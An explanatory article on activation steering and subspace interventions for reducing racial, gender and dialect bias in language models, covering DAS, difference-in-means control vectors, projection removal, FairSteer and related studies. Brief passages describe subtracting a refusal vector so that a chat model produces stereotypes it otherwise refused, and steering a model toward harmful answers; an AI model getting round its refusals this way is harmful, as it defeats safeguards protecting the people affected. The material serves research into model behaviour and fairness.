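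For Gemma, averaging the race part cut the BiasScore by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, more than either control did. In admissions, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates shrank from 12 points to 5, but the order of the groups reversed, with Black applicants now having the highest rate (63%) and white applicants the lowest (58%). Some bias may survive because the edit affects only the final token at one layer, so later layers can still use the name from earlier in the prompt.

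The results for Llama are much weaker. Its best IIA was lower, at 72% or 74% (the paper gives both figures). In admissions, averaging cut the BiasScore by a third, but the gap between the most and least accepted groups grew from 5.5 to 6 points, with white applicants now accepted more often than Asian ones. The model treated individual profiles more consistently without treating the groups more equally. In hiring, averaging made the disparity far worse. Acceptance of Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, while acceptance of white applicants rose from 50% to 85%.

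### Moving the edit to a new prompt

A company would want to find a race subspace once and use it for every decision. Nguyen and Tan tested whether this would work. They took the subspace they had learned from Gemma's admissions decisions and applied it at layer 11 in three new settings.

The intervention seemed to transfer to hiring. Averaging the race part of the activations cut the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by only 4 points. However, deleting a random subspace also cut the score to 3.95, with a similar rise in acceptance, so only part of the improvement can be credited to locating race in the activations. The same kind of random deletion had made Gemma reject everyone when applied at layers 10 and 12. Because this control is so erratic, I would want to see results from many random subspaces before relying on the comparison.

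The edit failed when the admissions prompt presented the same information as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. It lowered the BiasScore from 9.50 to 3.11 but also cut the acceptance rate by 37 points, to about 4%. Oddly, a subspace that Nguyen and Tan learned from the list format worked on the sentence format, cutting the score from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in acceptance.

The third setting stated the applicant's race explicitly. Averaging the race part of the activation reduced the BiasScore from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation reduced it almost as much, to 5.05, and changed the acceptance rate less. Nguyen and Tan count this as a failure to transfer. None of the transfers they tried with Llama worked, and one made the model accept every applicant.

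These tests are evidence that the learned subspace is not the model's general representation of race. Anyone using this method would need to repeat the search, or at least the evaluation, whenever the prompt changes.

### Does the edit use the model's own mechanism?

DAS looks for any subspace that produces the expected answer when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it can find one that the model does not normally use. The argument combines two directions. Activations differ between the two prompts along the first direction, but that difference does not affect later layers. A change along the second would affect the output, but the prompts do not differ there. Patching along either direction alone would not change the answer, but patching along their sum can, because the difference in the first direction causes a change in the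 second.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output and the second is zero without patching, so the third determines the output. Suppose the input is 1 and the patch uses activations from a run with input 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units' directions changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been replaced with 5, but the third unit still holds 1.

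Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives milk to someone, where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 feed-forward block that carried the order of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the block's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference, which is hard to explain if the block normally carries this information.

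In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind DAS reject the word "illusion". They point out that a sound explanation can also fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. But removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, as the test requires, means that patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Natural activations often vary along directions that later weights ignore, so a good subspace may include some of them.

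Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result because their own work often reaches about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the preference by almost half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

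The reply is a good objection to the test as a general definition of an illusion, but it is less convincing about the feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction there after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which cannot have learned anything about names. The two sides disagree less about the residual stream. A direction that Makelov and colleagues found there with DAS flipped 74.8% of answers, and it kept most of its effect after they removed the part that does not affect the relevant attention heads. They consider the residual stream, where Nguyen and Tan made their edits, safer because every update at a token has to pass through it.

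Patching the residual stream can still produce the right answer in the wrong way. Liu and Chen tested for this using planted pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81% to 100% of the successful DAS patches relied mainly on a planted pathway when that pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. On a grammar task in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, at most 7% did. The experiments don't measure how often such pathways arise without planting, but they show that a high IIA cannot rule them out.

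An unnatural pathway matters even to someone who only wants fairer decisions, because it may behave differently on other prompts. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the same patch gave the intended answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another. In an artificial task, they also found that subspaces transferred less well to new cases when their patches strayed further from natural activations. This could be one reason Gemma's race subspace failed on a bulleted list, although Nguyen and Tan did not test this explanation.

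Penalising unnatural activations is a partial remedy. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model a small penalty achieved this without lowering the IIA. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. In GPT-2, this cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate on the pronoun task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them, and most of the patches that still worked on the pronoun task used a planted pathway.

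## How a control vector is built

Nguyen and Tan's race subspace had 500 dimensions, and finding it required training. Most control vectors are a single direction, which a researcher can usually compute from a few dozen or a few hundred prompts without training.

### From contrast pairs to a direction

The researcher first writes contrast pairs. For gender, these might be sentences about a woman and the same sentences about a man. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions for behaviours such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. A language model can also write the pairs. For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's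 Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of passages for each of several dozen concepts, though the vector for xylophones still failed to make the steered model talk about them.

The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and records the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last token. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying all of them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, the activations for the two kinds of answer to their refusal questions separated suddenly at layer 10, and steering worked best around layer 13.

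Finally, the researcher reduces the recorded activations to one direction. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls difference in means the most established way to do this:

control vector = average activation over group A − average activation over group B

Suppose activations had only three numbers, with an average of (4, 3, 1) for sentences about women and (1, −1, 1) for sentences about men. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number has the same average in both groups, so it cancels. The projection of the women's average on this direction is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and that of the men's average is 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.2. Zero is therefore very close to the men's average rather than halfway between the groups, so an edit that sets the projection to zero would move the women's average much further than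 the men's.

Vectors from real models are much larger. The Gemma3-27B vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) have 5,376 numbers each and an average length of 4,664.

Not every concept has an opposite. Researchers can contrast women with men, but no single group is the opposite of Asian applicants. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* subtracts the average over 100 unrelated words instead. Another option, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes, is to subtract the average over the whole dataset. If a share *p* of the prompts belongs to group A, this gives

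average of A − average of everyone = (1 − p) × (average of A − average of the rest)

The vector points in the same direction as if the researcher had subtracted the average of only the other groups, but it is shorter. If a quarter of the prompts are about Asian applicants, it is 75% as long.

### Where the method and its name come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar in 2016 with pairs such as she/he, but they used fixed word vectors. In 2023, activation addition applied the idea to activations inside a language model by subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love". Panickssery and colleagues point out that the method does not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. With only one pair, every other difference between the prompts also ends up in the vector.

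In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed a more general approach and applied it to honesty, emotion, fairness and other concepts. They used a template to ask the model how much of a concept each text contained, and found that between 5 and 128 texts were typically enough. They also tried computing a new vector for every prompt by running the prompt with two opposite instructions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 54.0%, while a fixed vector raised it to 42.4%. Computing a vector for every prompt, however, more than triples the computation needed whenever the model is used.

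Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which applies difference in means to a large set of matched questions. Computing a vector took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

Zou and colleagues call their direction a "reading vector" and call whatever they apply to change the model a "controller". In early 2024, Theia Vogel explained Zou and colleagues' method and released software for it in a blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, which uses the name "control vector" throughout. Academic papers have since used the name too, including *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025), but "steering vector" is still more common.

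### Alternatives to difference in means

**Principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations and use the first component as the vector. This assumes that the concept is the largest source of variation among the differences. The method needs pairs, but not labels for which member of each pair has more of the concept. Labels are useful only at the end, for choosing the vector's sign, which PCA leaves arbitrary. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, checks which group has the higher average projection onto the vector and flips the vector if necessary.

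Standard PCA can miss the concept's direction because it first subtracts the average of its inputs, which here is the difference in means. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 4, 2) and (3, 4, −2). Subtracting their average, (3, 4, 0), leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), so PCA returns the third axis, which is unrelated to the concept. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. The inputs become (3, 4, 2) and (−3, −4, 2), and PCA returns (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction of the average difference.

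PCA and difference in means do not always produce similar vectors. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the sentiment vectors from the two methods for a Llama model had a cosine similarity of −0.54, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. But their measured effects on the output were about the same. The paper concludes that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour, but the effects would also match if both vectors had little effect.

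**Probe weights.** A linear probe assigns a weight to each number in an activation, and these weights form a direction. Training a probe requires labelled examples. Using its weights as a control vector assumes that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for changing it, which can easily be wrong. Suppose that in the three-number example the first number has a variance of 9 within each group and the second has a variance of 1. If the numbers vary independently, a standard classifier called linear discriminant analysis divides the difference between the groups on each number by that number's variance. This gives (3/9, 4/1, 0), or about (0.08, 1.00, 0) when scaled to length one. Relying mostly on the steadier second number makes sense for telling the groups apart, but adding this vector to an activation would barely change the first number, on which the groups differ by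 3.

This may be why adding a vector from logistic regression, another kind of probe, hardly changed what the model wrote in one of Zou and colleagues' experiments. Logistic regression was the most accurate of the methods they compared for reading how desirable a situation is, but difference in means did best overall. Probes can still produce usable vectors. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports good results with trained vectors for toxicity and sentiment. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a compromise, which uses probes to find the attention heads that best distinguish true answers from false ones and then shifts those heads along the difference in means.

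Difference in means has the opposite weakness. The two groups can overlap considerably along its direction even when a classifier separates them well, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates. *Selective Steering* describes the direction as one that "maximally separates" the groups, but it maximizes only the distance between their averages, not how well they can be told apart.

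Researchers can also train a vector directly with **gradient descent**. They add an arbitrary vector to the activations, measure how far the output is from a target, and adjust the vector to reduce the error while keeping the model's weights fixed. This requires a numerical target, such as equal logits for "she" and "he", and much more computation than averaging. Because the method assumes only that some vector meets the target, it may, like DAS, find a direction that the model does not normally use. It may also find one that makes "she" and "he" equally likely by damaging the model's ability to predict pronouns.

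**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many learned directions:

activation ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training makes the sum as accurate as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. For example, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 4.8 contributes (2.88, 3.84, 0) to the sum. A researcher can use the feature's direction as a control vector.

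Training the autoencoder takes a very large number of activations but no contrast pairs, and one autoencoder can supply vectors for many concepts. Somebody still has to find the right feature, usually by reading texts in which it is active, and may label it wrongly or incompletely. The method also assumes that the concept has its own feature, but gender, for example, might be spread over separate features for pronouns, women's names and family roles. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering in image models, includes a method that selects features automatically by training a classifier on the feature strengths and penalising it for using many of them.

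### Gender vectors without labels

Difference in means counts every prompt in a group equally, although some sentences suggest a gender much more strongly than others. Cyberey and colleagues used the model's own predictions to decide which group a prompt belongs to and how much it should count. The sentences whose gender the models had to name came from ChatGPT, which had written them around adjectives with masculine or feminine associations. In half of them, the researchers replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones. Each prompt's score, *s*, was the probability of a female answer minus that of a male one. Prompts that scored above 0.05 formed the female group and those below −0.05 the male group. The rest were neutral. To get the vector, they did the following for each gender, using 800 prompts:

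1. Subtract the average neutral activation from every activation in the group.
2. Average the results, using the size of each prompt's score as its weight, so that a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as 0.1.
3. Scale this average to length one.

The control vector is the female result minus the male one. Without the scaling, the neutral average would cancel in this subtraction, and the first step would have no effect.

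Cyberey and colleagues say this method needs no labelled data, but it does need a list of words for each group and a prompt directly about the concept. These requirements are harder to meet for a concept like political slant than for gender.

They also found a way to choose the layer without any steering, which saves compute. The usual approach is to steer at every layer and keep the one that works best. They computed a vector for each layer and checked, on separate prompts, whether the sign of the projection matched the sign of *s*. Each mismatch adds s² to the error, so getting the gender wrong on a prompt with a score of 0.9 adds 81 times as much error as on one with a score of 0.1. They chose the layer with the lowest error, leaving out the final 5% of layers.

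The table compares the weighted vectors with difference in means. "Correlation" is measured between the projection and *s* before any edit. "Bias" is the typical size of *s* (its root mean square). The edit is projection removal.

| Model | Original bias | Correlation, difference in means | Bias after edit | Correlation, weighted | Bias after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
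| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted vector left less bias in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in Ministral-8B. Some advantage in correlation is expected because the method uses *s* as its weights. The difference in remaining bias is stronger evidence for the method, especially in Qwen-7B, where difference in means had placed some strongly male prompts towards the female end. The correlation is a rough indicator of how well the edit will work, though Cyberey and colleagues consider it a good one. Llama-3.1-8B kept half its bias despite a correlation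 of 0.98, while Ministral-8B kept about a seventh with a correlation of 0.95.

These figures all come from prompts that ask about gender. To test the vectors on another task, Cyberey and colleagues had Qwen-1.8B fill in the missing pronoun in 1,200 sentences, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. After projection removal, the neutral pronoun was the most likely on average, and the male and female ones were about equally likely. But they calculated each probability as a share of the three pronouns' total, so the test can't show whether the edit made all three less likely.

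In another test, the same model had to say what a person with a given name does for work in a particular industry. The gaps between men's and women's names were among the largest for "software engineer" in technology and "nurse" in healthcare, and the edit narrowed the gaps for most of the common job titles. The prompts contained no gendered words apart from the names, so the vector evidently captured something the model infers from a name.

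The results are less clear in longer samples of text. When asked to imagine a woman called Tiffany, Qwen-1.8B described a kind and energetic mother before the edit. After the edit, it described a six-foot professional athlete with broad shoulders who played basketball and football. This is only one example, but the description seems to have moved towards a masculine stereotype instead of a neutral midpoint.

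Cyberey and colleagues then applied the method to race by asking models to guess a speaker's race from sentences in African American or mainstream white American English. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, projection removal made "black" and "white" answers about equally likely. The vector might represent dialect more than race, and because some of the sentences were tweets, it might also partly represent informality. They did not test whether projection removal would help an applicant whose name suggests their race.

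### What else gets into the vector

A control vector contains every consistent difference between the two groups of prompts, however many pairs are used. With 100 independent pairs, random noise in the average falls to a tenth of its size in a single pair, but a difference that all the pairs share stays the same size. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the way the task is framed often differ along with the concept.

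Answer letters are the easiest to analyse. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by whether the prompt ends in "A" or "B". If *q* is the share of questions in which the answer showing the behaviour is "A", the vector contains

(2q − 1) × (average activation for "A" − average activation for "B")

This is zero when *q* is one half. If 70% of the stereotyped answers are "A", the vector includes 40% of the difference between the letters, and part of its effect will be to make the model choose "A". Sometimes researchers want to remove a preference for one option's position, and in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues deliberately look for the direction of that preference.

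An early experiment with StereoSet, from late 2023, shows how much harder it is to control the meaning of the answers than their letters. It turned StereoSet items and some new prompts about gender into A/B questions, and computed vectors for gender, racial and religious bias in Llama 2 7B Chat. The stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers separated fairly well in a plot of the activations, but the plot doesn't show which differences between the answers separate them. The two continuations about the Hispanic neighbour, for example, differ in topic, tone and whether they contain a negation. Balancing the letters would not remove these differences, and if stereotyped answers are more negative in general, the vector will contain negativity as well.

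The bias vectors probably captured refusal too. All of them pointed partly away from a separate vector for refusing requests, perhaps because chat models have learned to avoid stereotyped answers. The model kept refusing the prompts about race and religion when the bias vectors were added, even at much higher strengths, although one would expect adding them to make refusals rarer. It produced stereotypes about those groups only when the experimenter also subtracted the refusal vector. Subtracting the refusal vector alone produced generic answers, so the stereotypes depended on the bias vectors too.

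Small changes in the wording of the prompts can bring unintended concepts into a control vector. When Vogel built a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs, she wrote the opposite prompt as "sober from psychedelic drugs" because "sober" alone would have brought in alcohol. Her vector for self-awareness made the model describe itself as a system for understanding human emotions, which she took as a sign that self-awareness and human emotion had become mixed. Similarly, if one answer in each pair names a person and the other is "unknown", the vector may represent how willing the model is to commit to an answer, whether or not that answer fits a stereotype.

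Vectors for different concepts can share the same contamination. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for six concepts, including risk, and found that a single component accounted for at least 68% of the variation among them in every model. The paper interprets this component as a general signal that someone has modified the prompt. Probes trained on the same concepts gave nearly perpendicular directions. The paper takes this as evidence that probes isolate each concept better, which is possible, but random directions in such high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular.

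Researchers can test for some of these problems by changing the pairs and rebuilding the vector. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for a self-preservation vector in Qwen3-8B, using stories about the concept. After masking the words most typical of those stories, the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, compared with 0.99 after masking random words. This suggests that this vector captured more than those words. Masking "she" and "he" in the same way would show how much of a gender vector comes from pronouns and how much from the stereotypes that a researcher wants to change.

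## How a control vector is applied

There are three common ways to edit an activation with a control vector. In the formulas below, *h* is the activation and *u* is the control vector scaled to length one, so *h · u* is the projection of *h* onto *u*.

- Addition: new activation = h + αu, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way.
- Projection removal: new activation = h − (h · u)u
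- Affine editing: new activation = h − (h · u)u + cu, where c is the projection that the researcher wants every activation to have.

In the previous section's example, the gender direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). The average projection was 4.8 for sentences about women and −0.2 for sentences about men, so the midpoint is 2.3. Suppose a new activation is (5, 5, 2), which has a projection of 3 + 4 = 7. The table shows how each edit changes this activation and the two averages.

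| Edit | New activation | New projection | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5, 2) | 7 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Subtract 3 units | (3.2, 2.6, 2) | 4 | 1.8 | −3.2 |
| Projection removal | (0.8, −0.6, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine editing to the midpoint | (2.18, 1.24, 2) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Adding the control vector can make the model's output more masculine or feminine in general, but it moves every activation by the same distance, so the two groups stay 5 units apart at that layer.

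The other two edits remove this difference by giving every activation the same value along the direction, but each uses a different value. Projection removal sets it to zero, which is very close to the men's average, so every activation ends up resembling a man's along this direction. This may explain why Qwen-1.8B described Tiffany as a broad-shouldered athlete after Cyberey and colleagues' edit. Affine editing uses the midpoint, which is equally far from both groups but not guaranteed to be neutral, because the model may not respond equally to equal distances.

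### Layer, tokens and strength

The best layer to steer depends on the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used contrastive activation addition to change seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering worked best 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Raj found these layers by steering at every layer in both directions, then trying a range of strengths at the nine layers around the best one.

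Some researchers steer at several layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a block of five neighbouring layers because no single layer accounts for the whole effect. Additions build up in the residual stream, so adding the same vector at five layers shifts the activations at the last layer about five times as far as adding it once. Each addition should therefore be smaller. Projection removal does not build up, but later layers can add the removed component back, which is a reason to repeat the removal at several layers.

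The edit can apply to every token or only to some. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes "prefix steering", which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a fixed number of positions, and schedules that gradually reduce the edit's strength to zero. Editing the last token of the prompt may be enough for a yes-or-no loan decision, but a long reference letter gives the model more time to return to its usual behaviour.

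Strengths from different papers are not comparable, since some researchers scale their vectors to length one and others don't. Activations also differ in length between layers and models. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Adding a vector of length 10 to activations with an average length of 50 gives a relative strength of 0.2.

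A stronger push produces more of the intended behaviour only up to a point. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, in a simplified model, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. Suppose the possible next words are "he", "she" and "lady", with logits of 2, 0 and −3, and each unit of strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The probability of "she" is 12% without steering and 42% at a strength of 2. At a strength of 6 it falls to 5%, because the logit of "lady" grows fastest and its probability has reached 95%. The peak comes at different strengths for different prompts, so no single setting is best for all prompts. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same pattern.

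Text often becomes incoherent before the vector fully controls the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that most personality traits were clearest at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero as strength increased. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used vectors at 16 layers to push Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers. All 313 answers were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3 and only 4 at a strength of 5.

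Fixed addition is also more likely to overshoot than a method that takes the current activation into account. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared fixed addition in Qwen3.6-27B with two methods that control the change more closely. As the strength increased, fixed addition landed up to 100 units from the target for compassion, while the other two methods stayed close to the target.

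Raj chose the strength by limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. With a limit of 3 points, 55 combinations had a usable strength, and 40 of these changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. But these settings lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points on a mathematics test that the limit did not cover, although Raj used only 64 of its questions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) adds that losses on knowledge and fluency tests do not predict when text will become incoherent, so someone also has to read the output.

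### Steering only when a probe detects bias

A vector that is always applied also changes answers that were already fine. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this in *FairSteer* by using a probe to decide when to steer. They built their method around BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. If the text does not answer the question, the correct answer is "unknown". Other versions supply the missing information, so the correct answer is either the grandfather or the grandson.

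FairSteer works in three steps:

1. Train a probe at each layer to predict from the last token's activation whether the model's answer will be biased. The training data combine BBQ's 58,492 questions with 10,266 from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, whose answers all count as unbiased.
2. Compute a difference-in-means vector from 110 ambiguous BBQ questions, ten for each of eleven categories. Each question appears once with the letter of the stereotyped answer and once with the letter for "unknown".
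3. Run the probe on each new prompt. If it gives an unbiased answer a probability below 0.5, add the vector to the last token's activation. Otherwise, leave the activation alone.

The paper's formula subtracts the unbiased activations from the biased ones, so adding the resulting vector would make the bias worse. This is presumably a misprint, because the text describes a vector pointing from the biased activations to the unbiased ones.

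Li and colleagues tested six models and steered each at a single layer between 13 and 15, which they chose by accuracy on 2,200 BBQ questions. BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share leaves out "unknown" answers. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong and 75% of the people it names fit the stereotype, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. The table gives accuracy on BBQ, with this bias score in brackets, both as percentages.

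| Model | No steering | Vector always on | Vector with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2 (2.4) | 39.3 (0.9) | 46.3 (1.0) |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6 (5.9) | 52.8 (0.1) | 74.0 (−0.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0 (13.6) | 62.2 (0.7) | 90.2 (1.5) |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3 (6.8) | 55.5 (0.3) | 65.4 (1.5) |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7 (5.0) | 55.5 (0.3) | 77.7 (0.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 (10.3) | 59.8 (2.3) | 73.4 (3.8) |

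Without the probe, the vector reduced bias in every model but made three of them less accurate, probably because it pushed them towards answering "unknown" even when the text identified the person. With the probe, accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points. The two Vicuna models have identical results for the vector alone, to two decimal places, so one of those entries is probably a copying error.

These gains may overstate the method's effect, because the probe's training and validation data covered all of BBQ, and Li and colleagues describe no separate test questions. UnQover, another set of questions whose accompanying text does not give the answer, is a fairer test because it was not used in training. Accuracy on UnQover rose in all six models, for example from 21% to 58% in Llama-3-8B. A prompting method called causal-guided active learning was more accurate in four of the six, and reached 99.8%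 in Llama-3-8B.

The effects outside question answering were smaller. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, the models' preference for stereotypes fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points. GPT-4 rated the bias of longer texts on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. This is weak evidence that the vector is harmless, because the probe was trained not to trigger on MMLU questions. Scores on two science tests that were not in the training data changed by at most 0.2 points, which is stronger evidence.

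The probe may miss kinds of bias that were not in its training data. Probes trained on a single BBQ category were at least 85% accurate on that category but mostly between 60% and 80% accurate on others. But the vectors for different categories were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that models represent fairness similarly across social groups. A simpler explanation is that all the vectors share the contrast between a named person and "unknown".

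### Tracing first, then steering

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses activation patching to choose the layers for a control vector that reduces models' bias toward continuing African American English text in Standard American English. For example, after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The study used open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and 17,479 tweets in African American English, which a Gemini model translated into Standard American English.

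To find the layers, the study used causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching. It added noise to words and phrases typical of the dialect, such as "finna", and then restored the original activations one at a time. The study selected the four layers at which restoring an activation did most to make the model continue in African American English. At each of these, it averaged the difference between the two dialects over 7,000 pairs of texts, scaled the result to length one and applied it to every token:

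new activation = h + βwu

Here β is the overall strength and w is the layer's weight. The four weights are proportional to the tracing effects and add up to 1.

The table shows how often each model chose the African American English continuation after a context in that dialect, on 2,000 test pairs. The last column shows how often the model chose the Standard English continuation after a Standard English context, before and after steering. All figures are percentages. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights.

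| Model | No edit | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering | Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 → 88.7 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 → 78.2 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 → 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 → 72.6 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 → 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 → 87.7 |

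Steering worked better than the alternatives in every model, but the models still switched to Standard English in a third to a half of cases. A broader measure of their preference for Standard English, based on log-probabilities, fell by only 7% to 21%. Steering also made the models more consistent in labelling the sentiment of tweets. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%.

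The side effects were modest at the chosen strengths. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose by less than 5% on Standard English in five models and by 19% in Phi-3. Scores on MMLU and a mathematics test changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Higher strengths did more damage. On the validation data, Phi-4's score after Standard English contexts fell from 89% to 68% at the highest strength.

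Three native speakers from the research team also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text a better match for the writer's dialect in 73% of comparisons and the unsteered text in 10%. They flagged exaggerated dialect less often in the steered texts (5%) than in the unsteered ones (35%).

The study's formula limits the combined length of the additions at all four layers to 1. The previous section's vectors for Gemma3-27B, one of the six models, were thousands of units long. Additions this small should have almost no effect, so the study probably rescaled the vector in a step the formula omits.

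The study also tested whether tracing the layers helped. Steering at four random layers achieved about 30% to 70% of the reduction in the log-probability measure, depending on the model. The traced layers did better in all six models, but only they were weighted by importance, so the weights could explain part of the advantage.

### A framework for counterfactual fairness

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would stay the same had the person belonged to a different group. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) apply this idea in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. They create a counterfactual version of each person's record, find the layer that contributes most to the difference in predictions, and steer that layer using the difference between the two versions' activations.

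The researchers tested the procedure on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables and is not a language model. They used two datasets, one on urinary tract infections in young children and the other, COMPAS, on reoffending by criminal defendants. They made one set of counterfactuals by changing only the person's recorded race. For the other set, a language model also changed details that it predicted race would affect.

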